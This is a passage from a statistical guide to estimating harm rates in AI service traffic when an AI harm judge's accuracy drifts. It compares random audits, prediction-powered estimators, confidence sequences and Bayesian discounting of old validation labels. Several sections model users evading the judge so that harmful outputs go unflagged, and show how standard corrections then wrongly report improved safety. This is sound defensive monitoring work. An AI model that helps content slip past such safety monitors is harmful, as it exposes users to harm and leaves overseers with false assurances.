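Ameur and colleagues' benchmark of four agents provides the clearest comparison. Correction with transported error rates had a coverage of only 1.6%, while random audits of the same agents' records had a coverage of 93.9% under uniform sampling and 95.0% under the two-wave rule. With the audits, the average error fell from 16.8 points to 2.3 and 2.1 respectively, and no agent's estimate had a bias above 0.3 points. The benchmark treated expert labels as correct, so it tests the statistical methods but not the accuracy of the labelling.

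Fiedler found the same contrast in simulations that compared two models. The tuned prediction-powered estimator, which used labels from each model, stayed near its nominal coverage as the judge got worse, but the correction that reused one model's error rates for both did not.

Li tested audits on real agents and judges, using the 20 pairs of coding-agent versions described earlier. In each simulated audit, Li drew tasks at random, looked up the true results for both versions, and estimated the difference in success rates. Intervals from the tuned estimator contained the true difference 89.5% of the time with 20 audited tasks and 94.4% with 160. Intervals based only on the judges' verdicts contained it in 80% of comparisons.

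The judges added little precision. The table gives the average width of the interval with 80 audited tasks.

| Method | Coding agents | Web agents |
|---|---|---|
| True labels alone | 14.9 points | 15.8 points |
| Basic prediction-powered estimator | 19.8 points | 17.6 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimator | 14.2 points | 13.8 points |
| Extra labels where the judge's two verdicts differ | 15.0 points | 14.6 points |

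The tuned estimator narrowed the interval by about 5% for coding agents and 13% for web agents, while the untuned one widened it in both cases. Li attributes the small gain partly to the paired design, because two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, which leaves few differences for a judge to predict. A monthly harm rate is a single level rather than a paired difference, so a judge can help more, but how much it helps still depends on how closely its flags follow harm.

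None of these tests involved events as rare as harm in the running example. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses machine-learning predictions to choose what to label, reports severe undercoverage on one dataset and attributes it to the difficulty of studying rare events with few labels. This is consistent with the 60% coverage calculated above. Random sampling makes the estimate unbiased, but a large-sample interval can still be unreliable when the sample contains only a few harmful cases.

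### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Because the system counts views instead of posts, a violating image counts more the more often people see it.

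Each day the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection grows with its views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps low-scoring items from having a negligible chance of selection. The estimator divides each sampled item's views by its selection probability, adds up the results for violating items, and divides that total by the same sum for all sampled items.

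Sampling risky items more often produced 6 to 11 times as many violating items per label as sampling by views alone. The risk score affects only which items get sampled, so if it becomes less accurate, the interval gets wider but the estimate stays unbiased. When Pinterest replaces the scoring model, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that the estimates agree. Its dashboards also show an effective sample size, which falls when a few items with very large weights dominate the estimate.

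With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, the system can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average, relative to its usual level. Dobi and colleagues treat this detection range as a best case because it assumes that sampling errors are independent from day to day. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders cannot check the estimates.

A language model assigns the labels, because people could not read that many items a day. Random sampling removes the estimate's dependence on the safety models that supply the risk scores, but accuracy drift can still enter through the labelling model, whose sensitivity and false-positive rate can change. Pinterest sends a random subsample to human reviewers and retests the model on expert-labelled sets, but it prefers monitoring the model's error rates to correcting the published figure for them.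 The reported interval therefore covers only sampling error. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, labelling quality and shifts in topic cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, and that more labels alone cannot fix this.

A team with a harm judge could copy the sampling design at a smaller scale and keep people as the final labellers. If the team uses a stronger AI model for most of the labels, the subsample that people label also has to be random, and the interval for the harm rate should include the uncertainty from that subsample.

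### Checking the results before the audit ends

Teams usually check an audit's results before all the labels are in. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if the team calculates it once, at a planned point. If the team recalculates it after every batch and stops when the result looks decisive, each check adds another chance of error. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 records and recalculated the interval after every record. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the streams.

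A confidence sequence is a series of intervals designed to contain the true rate at every look. In the same simulation, all the intervals contained it in 99.5% of streams. The construction works like a series of bets. For each candidate harm rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one pound and bets, as each label arrives, that the true rate differs from the candidate. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever holding 20 pounds is at most one in 20. The sequence drops a candidate once its gambler reaches 20 pounds. The chance of dropping the true rate is therefore at most one in 20 whenever the team stops, even if it changes its sampling probabilities along the way, as long as it sets them before seeing the labels they apply to.

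This makes the interval wider, sometimes much wider when harm is rare, because one label can move the estimate by up to 1/φ and the bets must be small enough that the gambler never goes bankrupt. With a minimum φ of 1/985, each bet must stay below about a thousandth of the usual size. A team that needs only four weekly looks may do better with four ordinary intervals at the 98.75% level, which are about 27% wider than 95% intervals when the normal approximation is adequate.

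The guarantee also requires the rate being estimated to stay constant. Ameur and colleagues state it for a frozen agent on independently drawn tasks. If a service's harm rate doubles halfway through the month, there is no single rate for the confidence sequence to contain. One solution is to wait until the month is over and audit its complete log, whose harm rate can no longer change. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) develops confidence sequences for a fixed dataset like this. A model predicts which records most need checking, people verify them, and the interval remains valid no matter when they stop.

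### How an audit can go wrong

**Labeller error.** An audit removes the judge's errors from the estimate, but the labellers' own errors remain. If labellers wrongly mark one harmless output in 500 as harmful, a simple random audit will give an estimate of 0.76% instead of 0.56%. If they overlook a tenth of the harmful outputs, the estimate will be 0.51%. False alarms distort the estimate more, for the same reason as with the judge, but they are easy to fix. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 15 outputs marked harmful, and a second person can read all of them. Checking for overlooked harm requires rereading a random share of the outputs marked harmless.

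Labellers should not see the judge's verdict, because they may follow it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an audit of WildGuard, an AI harm judge, in which labellers worked independently, without knowing the judge's verdict or which model had written the output. They resolved all 227 of their disagreements before comparing any labels with the judge's verdicts. WildGuard's weighted accuracy was 88.0%, below the 90% the researchers had predicted, and only about 60% of its flags were correct on two sets of adversarial prompts.

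Li's results suggest first rereading the outputs on which judge and label disagree. An AI adjudicator, shown the official fix but neither the test results nor the judges' verdicts, disputed only about 3% of test results on which the tests and all the judges had agreed. It disputed 23% of failures that most judges had accepted and 49% of passes that most had rejected. The adjudicator may itself be wrong, but checking for disagreement between judge and label is an easy way to find doubtful labels. In a harm audit, the most important outputs to reread are those labelled harmful that the judge did not flag, because they carry the largest weight.

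**Privacy exclusions.** Some customers may not allow people to read their conversations, so those outputs have zero probability of being selected. The team can assume an upper limit on their harm rate, as it would for a language with no usable labels. If the excluded outputs make up 5% of traffic and their harm rate is at most three times the 0.56% found in the rest, the overall rate is at most 0.62%. The team needs to justify this limit, because people who intend harm may be the most likely to choose a setting that keeps their conversations private.

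One user may produce dozens of harmful outputs in a single conversation. This causes problems if the team samples whole conversations, but not if it draws individual outputs at random and wants only that month's rate. Suppose it samples 200 conversations of ten outputs each, and the correlation of harm within a conversation is 0.3. The variance is then 3.7 times as large as it would be with independent outputs, so the 2,000 labels give only as much precision as about 540 independent ones. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measured the effect of ignoring such grouping, using video frames grouped by broadcast. Intervals that treated frames as independent contained the true value 25% to 54% of the time. Intervals that allowed for the grouping contained it 93% to 95% of the time, except in one setting with few labelled broadcasts, where the figure was 88%.

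Clustering also matters for any claim about other months. If a few prolific users caused half of the harm, next month's rate will depend on whether they return, and the interval for this month's log doesn't account for that.

An audit covers only the period its sample came from. If the evasive phrasing spread in the last week of the month and the sample came from the first three weeks, the audit's estimate would still be about 0.56% when the month's true rate was 1.06%. The team can avoid this by drawing a few outputs every day or by sampling from the full log at the end of the month. If the team uses January's audit to interpret March's flags, it again has to make an assumption about drift, though over a shorter gap than the one since validation.

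**Samples drawn only from flags.** Many teams already have people review the outputs that the judge flags. These reviews give a precise figure for confirmed harm, 0.51% in the running example, which is a sound lower limit on the harm rate. They contain no information about missed harm, because unflagged outputs had no chance of selection. Choi and colleagues connect this kind of selective checking to verification bias in medical statistics, which arises when doctors confirm the diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive. User reports and conversations that a reviewer found interesting have the same defect, since nobody knows how likely each one was to be selected. Adding 1,000 random unflagged outputs to the existing reviews would turn them into the stratified audit described above.

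## Choosing, combining and reporting the methods

A random audit gives a valid estimate however the judge has drifted, but it needs fresh human labels every month. The cheaper methods each assume something about the drift, and can fail when the judge's accuracy changes in a way that the assumption doesn't cover. Suppose users of the service in the running example have learned to evade the judge. The true harm rate is 1%, live sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.40, and the false-positive rate is still 1%. The judge then flags 1.39% of outputs, with 0.40 percentage points coming from harmful outputs and 0.99 from false alarms.

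Harm has nearly doubled from 0.56%, yet the flag rate has dropped from 1.5%. The usual correction gives a harm rate of 0.44%, with an interval from 0.13% to 0.75%. This interval excludes the true rate, and a team that trusted the estimate would report that the service had become safer.

### Three cases, seven intervals

The table compares this missed-harm case with two others. In the no-drift case, the judge is as accurate as it was in validation. In the false-alarm case, the false-positive rate has risen to 1.4% and the true harm rate is only 0.11%. These two cases produce the same flag rate, 1.5%, so any method that uses only flags and old labels must give the same interval for both.

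| Method | No drift (true rate 0.56%) | More false alarms (true rate 0.11%) | Missed harm (true rate 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard correction | 0.25% to 0.87% | 0.25% to 0.87% (misses) | 0.13% to 0.75% (misses) |
| Discount weight of 0.18 on harmless labels | 0% to 1.29% | 0% to 1.29% | 0% to 1.17% |
| Drift distribution for f only | 0.06% to 1.10% | 0.06% to 1.10% | 0.04% to 0.98% (misses) |
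| Drift distribution for f, with s likely to fall | 0.07% to 1.6% | 0.07% to 1.6% | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| Drift range, with sampling error | 0% to 1.74% | 0% to 1.74% | 0% to 1.55% |
| Random audit of 2,000 | 0.27% to 0.98% | 0.01% to 0.36% | 0.61% to 1.54% |
| Audit of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged | 0.46% to 0.84% | 0.08% to 0.42% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The settings are the same as in the earlier sections: f typically drifts by 0.3 points, s drops by an average of 0.7 on the log-odds scale, and the drift range lets s fall by up to 0.30. The audit rows are for the case where labellers find about as many harmful outputs as expected.

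In the missed-harm case, the discounted interval contains the true rate of 1% only because its upper limit assumes that the false-positive rate might have fallen to 0.35%, which would make most flags genuine. In fact, the false-positive rate stayed the same and sensitivity changed, and discounting the harmless labels doesn't allow for a change in sensitivity.

Suppose people now read all 13,900 flagged outputs in every million and confirm that 4,000 are harmful. Confirmed harm is then 0.40% of traffic, and the harm rate is 0.40% divided by the sensitivity, s. The false-positive rate no longer matters, so the interval depends entirely on what the team believes about sensitivity.

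| Assumption about sensitivity | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Validation labels at full weight | 0.43% to 0.46% |
| Discount weight of 0.18 (90 labels) | 0.42% to 0.48% |
| Discount weight of 0.065 (33 labels) | 0.40% to 0.50% |
| Limits of 0.60 and 0.95 | 0.42% to 0.67% |
| Drop averaging 0.7 on the log-odds scale | 0.44% to 1.00% |

Reading every flagged output gave the team better data, but under most of these assumptions the interval still misses the true rate by a wide margin. Even with the distribution designed for evasion, the interval only just reaches 1%, because that distribution assigns a probability of about 2.5% to a sensitivity below 0.40. A team that reads all its flagged outputs should therefore use its remaining labels on unflagged traffic. If it labels 2,000 random unflagged outputs, it will find about 12 harmful ones, and the interval becomes 0.71% to 1.43%.

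The split audit gives a much narrower interval than the simple audit in the no-drift case, but no narrower an interval in the missed-harm case. It gains precision by concentrating on flagged items, which contain only 40% of the harm in the missed-harm case.

An audit can also give a misleading result by chance. In his biology test, Fiedler also applied the tuned prediction-powered estimator with separate labels for each model. It put Gemma 13 to 15 points ahead of Qwen when the true lead was 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. All four intervals used the same division of the questions into labelled and test sets, so the three misses are closer to one failure than to three independent ones.

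### Updating old labels with live ones

A team with some live labels doesn't have to choose between them and the validation set. It can discount the old labels and add the new ones at full weight. Suppose labellers find 40 harmful outputs in live traffic and the judge flagged 26 of them, compared with 450 of 500 in validation. The combined sensitivity is

s = (450 × a0 + 26) / (500 × a0 + 40).

The last column applies the result to the running example, with a flag rate of 1.5% and f still at 1.0%.

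| a0 | Old labels count as | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.91 | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.64% |
| 0.065 | 33 | 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.86 | 0.66% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.78% |

At full weight (a0 = 1), the old labels outnumber the live ones by more than twelve to one, and the pooled interval for the judge's sensitivity lies entirely above the interval from the live labels alone. The estimates from the two samples differ by 4.7 standard errors, so sensitivity has almost certainly fallen on live traffic, but the pooled interval is narrow and doesn't show the fall.

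Survey statisticians face the same imbalance. In *Bayesian Predictive Inference When Integrating a Non-probability Sample and a Probability Sample*, Nandram and Rao (2023) combine a small random sample with an uncontrolled sample five to ten times as large. They discount whichever sample supplies the prior so that it cannot dominate. They also agree with earlier work that the uncontrolled sample should supplement the random one, because a large biased sample gives a wrong estimate with a small variance. A validation set is also an uncontrolled sample, because it does not come from the live traffic that the estimate describes.

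The 40 live cases must come from a search that did not depend on the judge. If they were found by reading the outputs the judge flagged, its measured sensitivity would be 100%. Random sampling avoids this problem but is slow. At harm rates of 0.6% to 0.8%, finding 40 harmful outputs requires labeling 5,000 to 7,000 outputs.

If the team searched flagged and unflagged traffic at different rates, it has to weight the results. Suppose the split audit finds 337 harmful outputs among 1,000 flagged and one among 1,000 unflagged. The unweighted sensitivity is 337/338, or 99.7%. Weighted by the inverse of their sampling probabilities, these cases represent 5,055 flagged and 985 missed harmful outputs, so sensitivity is 0.84. The estimate is also far less certain than 338 cases would suggest, because it depends on a single missed output. The exact binomial interval for one in 1,000 corresponds to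 between 25 and about 5,500 missed outputs, or a sensitivity between 0.48 and 0.99.

Updating the false-positive rate is less useful. A random audit large enough to measure f well already estimates the harm rate directly.

### Letting the data choose the discount

Once live labels exist, how well they agree with the validation labels can help set the weight, a0. The normalized power prior treats a0 as an unknown with its own prior, usually a beta distribution. For each possible weight, the discounted validation labels predict how many of the 40 live harmful outputs the judge will flag. Weights that predict the observed count well become more probable. With a uniform prior, a0 has a mean of 0.50, and observing 26 flagged outputs lowers the mean to about 0.06.

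The method responds strongly to disagreement but hardly at all to agreement. If the judge had flagged 36 of the 40, exactly matching its validation rate, the average weight would rise only from 0.50 to 0.53. Pawel and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. Write v₀ for the sampling variance of the old estimate, v₁ for that of the live one and d for the gap between them. At a given a0, the probability density of the gap is proportional to

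1/√(v₁ + v₀/a0) × exp( −d² / [2(v₁ + v₀/a0)] ).

If the estimates agree exactly, d is zero and the exponential equals 1. With unlimited live labels, v₁ is also zero and the density is proportional to √a0, so perfect agreement favours a weight of 1 over a weight of 0.25 by a factor of only two. A Beta(p, q) prior on the weight becomes at best Beta(p + ½, q), so under a uniform prior the weight's posterior mean cannot exceed 0.60. This result is exact for normal data and approximate for counts.

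*Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. It also proves the other half of the asymmetry, that if the old and new data differ by any fixed amount, however small, the weight on the old data goes to zero as both datasets grow. Pawel and colleagues call the failure to pool fully undesirable. Shen and colleagues call that view misguided, because concentrating on a0 = 1 would require proof from the data that both datasets came from the same source. Shen and colleagues' view is more convincing for a harm judge, because one matching month is little evidence about typical drift and a method that does not pool fully errs towards a wider interval.

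A uniform prior on a0 is less neutral than it looks, because any prior on the weight implies a prior on the variation between settings. Shen and colleagues show how to translate one into the other in the paper on hierarchical models described earlier. By their formula, a weight of 0.5 implies a typical gap equal to the old estimate's standard error. For sensitivity, that is 1.3 points, compared with a τ of 5.1 points among the five target-model versions. As with a fixed weight, the implied gap shrinks as validation labels accumulate.

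The choice of prior can change the conclusion. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues reanalysed a lupus trial in 92 children, borrowing data from 1,125 adults. Under one of their recommended priors for the weight given to the adult data, the estimated benefit, as a log odds ratio, was 0.47 (interval 0.15 to 0.79). Under a prior that discouraged borrowing, it was 0.44 (interval −0.13 to 1.00), and the interval included zero. They propose choosing the prior based on the largest difference between datasets that the analyst would tolerate. In a simulated example with 30 old and 30 new observations, priors chosen this way to minimize error had a mean squared error 5% to 12% lower than a uniform prior.

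Other rules allow full pooling. The empirical Bayes version, one of the remedies that Pawel and colleagues list, uses the single weight that makes the live data most probable. If the judge flags 36 of 40 harmful cases, that weight is 1. But a judge whose sensitivity had fallen to 0.80 would still flag at least 36 of 40 about 8% of the time, and the rule would then give all 500 old labels full weight.

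Bennett, White and colleagues (2021) instead base the weight on the probability that the old and new rates agree within chosen bounds (*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*). With bounds of 10 percentage points, a simple version of this rule gives a weight of about 0.02 for 26 of 40 and 0.94 for 36 of 40. A team can explain the bounds to people who have never heard of a power prior, but the rule has the same weakness as empirical Bayes, because a month in which the observed rates agreed by chance would count as strong evidence of stability.

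### Priors that can drop the old data

The commensurate prior models the gap directly. In Bennett and colleagues' version, the live log-odds follow a normal distribution centred on the old log-odds, and the precision (one divided by the variance) has its own prior. This is the earlier drift distribution, except that the live labels help to estimate its spread. There is again only one gap from which to estimate the precision, so its prior matters a great deal.

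Two priors from the clinical literature have mean precisions of 100 and 20, which correspond to drifts of about 0.10 and 0.22 on the log-odds scale. For sensitivity, the estimated drift across the five target-model versions was 0.57. The two priors give a drift at least that large a probability of about 3% and 14%, respectively, so a team should check them before using them. Bennett and colleagues also warn that fitting both datasets together lets the live labels shift the old estimate towards the live data. The old and live data then look more alike than they are, which increases the borrowing. Holding the old estimate fixed prevents this.

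A robust mixture prior considers two explanations at once. Under one, the old data describe live traffic. Under the other, they are irrelevant and the prior is vague. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies (2026)* describes the starting weight on the vague part as a measure of scepticism about the old data. If w is the starting weight on the old data, then after seeing the live labels it becomes

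w × m₁ / [w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂],

where m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities of the live result under the old-data part and the vague part. For 26 flagged out of 40, the validation labels give m₁ = 0.00004 and a uniform prior gives m₂ = 1/41, or 0.024. Starting from w = 0.5, the weight on the old data falls to 0.2%. The next table compares this with the normalized power prior.

| Live harmful outputs flagged | Average a0, learned | Sensitivity with learned a0 | Mixture weight on old data | Sensitivity with mixture |
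|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 40 (0.90) | 0.53 | 0.90 | 89% | 0.90 |
| 32 of 40 (0.80) | 0.44 | 0.87 | 56% | 0.84 |
| 26 of 40 (0.65) | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.2% | 0.64 |

The mixture drops the old validation labels almost entirely when they clearly conflict with the new ones, but it handles moderate conflict less well. At 32 of 40, it still gives the old labels more than half the weight, and the distribution for sensitivity has a tall, narrow peak at 0.89 and a low, broad one near 0.80. The average of 0.84 falls between the peaks, at a value that is unlikely under either explanation.

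Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, found the same pattern in simulated trials with 15 old patients and 20 new ones. False positives were most common when the old and new means differed by about two of the old data's standard errors. That gap was large enough to mislead but too small for the mixture to discard the old data. They treat strongly separated peaks as a sign of unresolved conflict that analysts should investigate. A team with a harm judge should show both peaks and label additional harmful outputs before reporting an average.

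The vague part of the prior must not be too vague, or it will give every particular result a low probability and the weight will shift to the old data even when they fit the new result poorly. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. If the team replaced the uniform prior with a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 on the log-odds scale, the weight on the old data for a result of 32 of 40 would rise from 56% to about 84%. That distribution puts most of its probability on sensitivities very close to 0 or 1, even though it looks uninformative.

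Small live samples also leave conflicts between old and new data unresolved. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights (2023)* uses a trial in which eight earlier studies suggested that about a quarter of placebo patients would respond. If four of six new patients had responded, that result would have had a probability of 0.043 under a prior based on the earlier studies and 0.143 under a uniform prior. If the two priors had started with equal weights, the one based on the earlier studies would still have kept about 23% of the weight.

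A simple mixture treats the judge's accuracy as either unchanged or unknown, so neither part allows for ordinary drift. Alt and colleagues describe a version whose informative part is a hierarchical model's prediction for a new setting, which already includes the usual variation between settings. When that prediction uses the spread across the five target-model versions, 26 of 40 is unlikely but plausible, and the informative part keeps about 20% of the weight instead of 0.2%. This version suits a team with several past groups and a few dozen live harmful labels, because it gives the old data less weight to allow for normal drift and can still abandon them when the judge fails badly.

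### Which method to use

The main constraint is how many live outputs people can label. The figures below are for a service like the running example and would be different at other harm and flag rates.

| Live labels per month | Approach | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| None | Widen the standard interval for drift | A harm rate that depends on the stated drift |
| About 400 | Label random flagged outputs and put limits on s | A lower limit on harm, whatever f has done |
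| About 1,000 to 2,000 | Split audit of flagged and unflagged outputs | Lower and upper limits, whatever s and f have done |
| 20,000 or more | Simple random audit, tuned with the judge's flags | A rate within about 0.1 points |

Without live labels, a team should choose how to widen the interval based on the direction in which it expects the judge's accuracy to drift. If accuracy could drift in either direction and past groups provide a value for τ, a discount is enough. If the team expects a particular change, such as users learning to evade the judge, it needs a drift distribution skewed in that direction. If it cannot defend any distribution, it should report a drift range. Before using any of these methods, it should correct for any change in traffic mix and rescore the fixed validation set, which needs no new labels.

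A team that can label a few hundred outputs should choose them based on the problem it suspects. If it suspects that false alarms have risen, it should label flagged outputs. With 400 of these labels, confirmed harm in the running example would be 0.51%, with a margin of 0.07 points, and no change in f could affect that estimate. If the team suspects evasion, it should label unflagged outputs.

The choice of method also depends on the decision, because some claims need less evidence than others. To show that the harm rate is above a threshold, a team needs only enough confirmed harmful flags to exceed it. To show that the rate is below the threshold, the team also needs an upper bound on missed harm.

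Suppose the threshold is 1% and labelling 400 flagged outputs gives an upper bound of 0.58% on confirmed harm. To show that total harm is below the threshold, the team must then show that missed harm is below 0.42%, which it can do by labelling about 700 random unflagged outputs and finding no harm. If the judge's sensitivity is still 0.90, the team will find none about two-thirds of the time. The 1,100 labels would take about 37 hours at two minutes each. That is worthwhile if the alternative is to delay a launch or miss a real rise in harm, but it may not be for an internal chart that nobody acts on.

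A claim about month-to-month change can rely more heavily on the judge, unless a new target model went live between the two months, in which case the team should audit both.

The methods also work well together. A team could correct each language separately, read a sample of flags, update s from the few missed cases it finds, and set limits for a language with no labels. It should settle on this plan before looking at the results. Fiedler warns against choosing an estimator because it gives the most favourable answer. In the table of three cases, the same 15,000 flags can support an upper limit of 0.87% or 1.74%, so a team could easily make that mistake.

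### What to report

In a checklist for studies that use AI judges, Fiedler asks authors to state what they are estimating, how they corrected the estimate, how many labels they used and which sources of randomness the interval covers. Fiedler also asks for s, specificity and J with intervals and, for comparisons, the difference in J between models. The checklist needs a few more entries for an estimate of harm in live traffic, because the labels and the traffic come from different times. The second column fills them in for the running example, with invented dates.

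| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of March outputs that are harmful under the written labelling standard |
| Populations and dates | Validation outputs from five target-model versions, labelled in January; all live outputs from 1 to 31 March |
| Raw counts | 15,000 of 1,000,000 live outputs flagged; 450 of 500 harmful and 50 of 5,000 harmless validation outputs flagged |
| Judge quality | s = 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93); f = 1.0% (0.7% to 1.3%); J = 0.89 (0.86 to 0.92) |
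| Interval without drift | 0.25% to 0.87%, sampling error only |
| Interval with drift | 0% to 1.29%, with old labels counted as 900 harmless and 33 harmful |
| Source of the drift size | Differences between the five versions, which imply 0.23 points for f, rounded up to 0.3 |
| Tipping points | Harm reaches 1% if s falls to 0.51 or f falls to 0.61%; it is zero if f rises to 1.5% |

A reader who disagrees with an assumption can redo the calculation from raw counts, but not from a corrected percentage alone. The counts also show when an interval is based on very little data. For example, two audits might both report 0.55% when one found 11 harmful outputs and the other found 110.

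The report should give both intervals, because the gap between them shows how much of the uncertainty comes from judgement. In the example, allowing for drift raises the upper limit from 0.87% to 1.29%, which is above the 1% threshold. The report should also give the source of the drift size, so that readers can decide how far to trust this result. Here the drift size was estimated from only five versions, so the report should add that the data are consistent with a τ for f as large as 1.05 points. If an expert supplied the drift size instead, the report should state the expert's role and include the result with the drift size doubled.

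The mathematics results described earlier showed why a reassuring diagnostic should not replace the wider interval. According to Fiedler, old error rates can be reused only if the interval for the difference in J includes zero, but that alone is not enough to justify reusing them. When J is low or has clearly changed, he advises making a weaker claim, because switching to another estimator may not be enough to support the original one.

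Finally, the report should list in advance the events that would void the estimate:

- The provider changes the judge model or someone edits its prompt.
- A new target model goes live, or the service starts blocking outputs by the judge's own score.
- The labelling standard changes, so that old and new labels no longer mean the same thing.
- Someone discovers a phrasing that gets harmful outputs past the judge.
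- The flag rate falls below the lowest false-positive rate in the drift range.
- A language or product with no validation labels grows beyond a stated share of traffic.

The team can correct for some of these changes quickly. After a change to the judge, it can rescore the validation outputs and recalculate s and f the same day. After a change to the labelling standard, it has to relabel at least a sample of those outputs. If there is a new target model or a known evasion, the team needs labels from live traffic. Until it has them, it should publish the estimate only for the days before the change.
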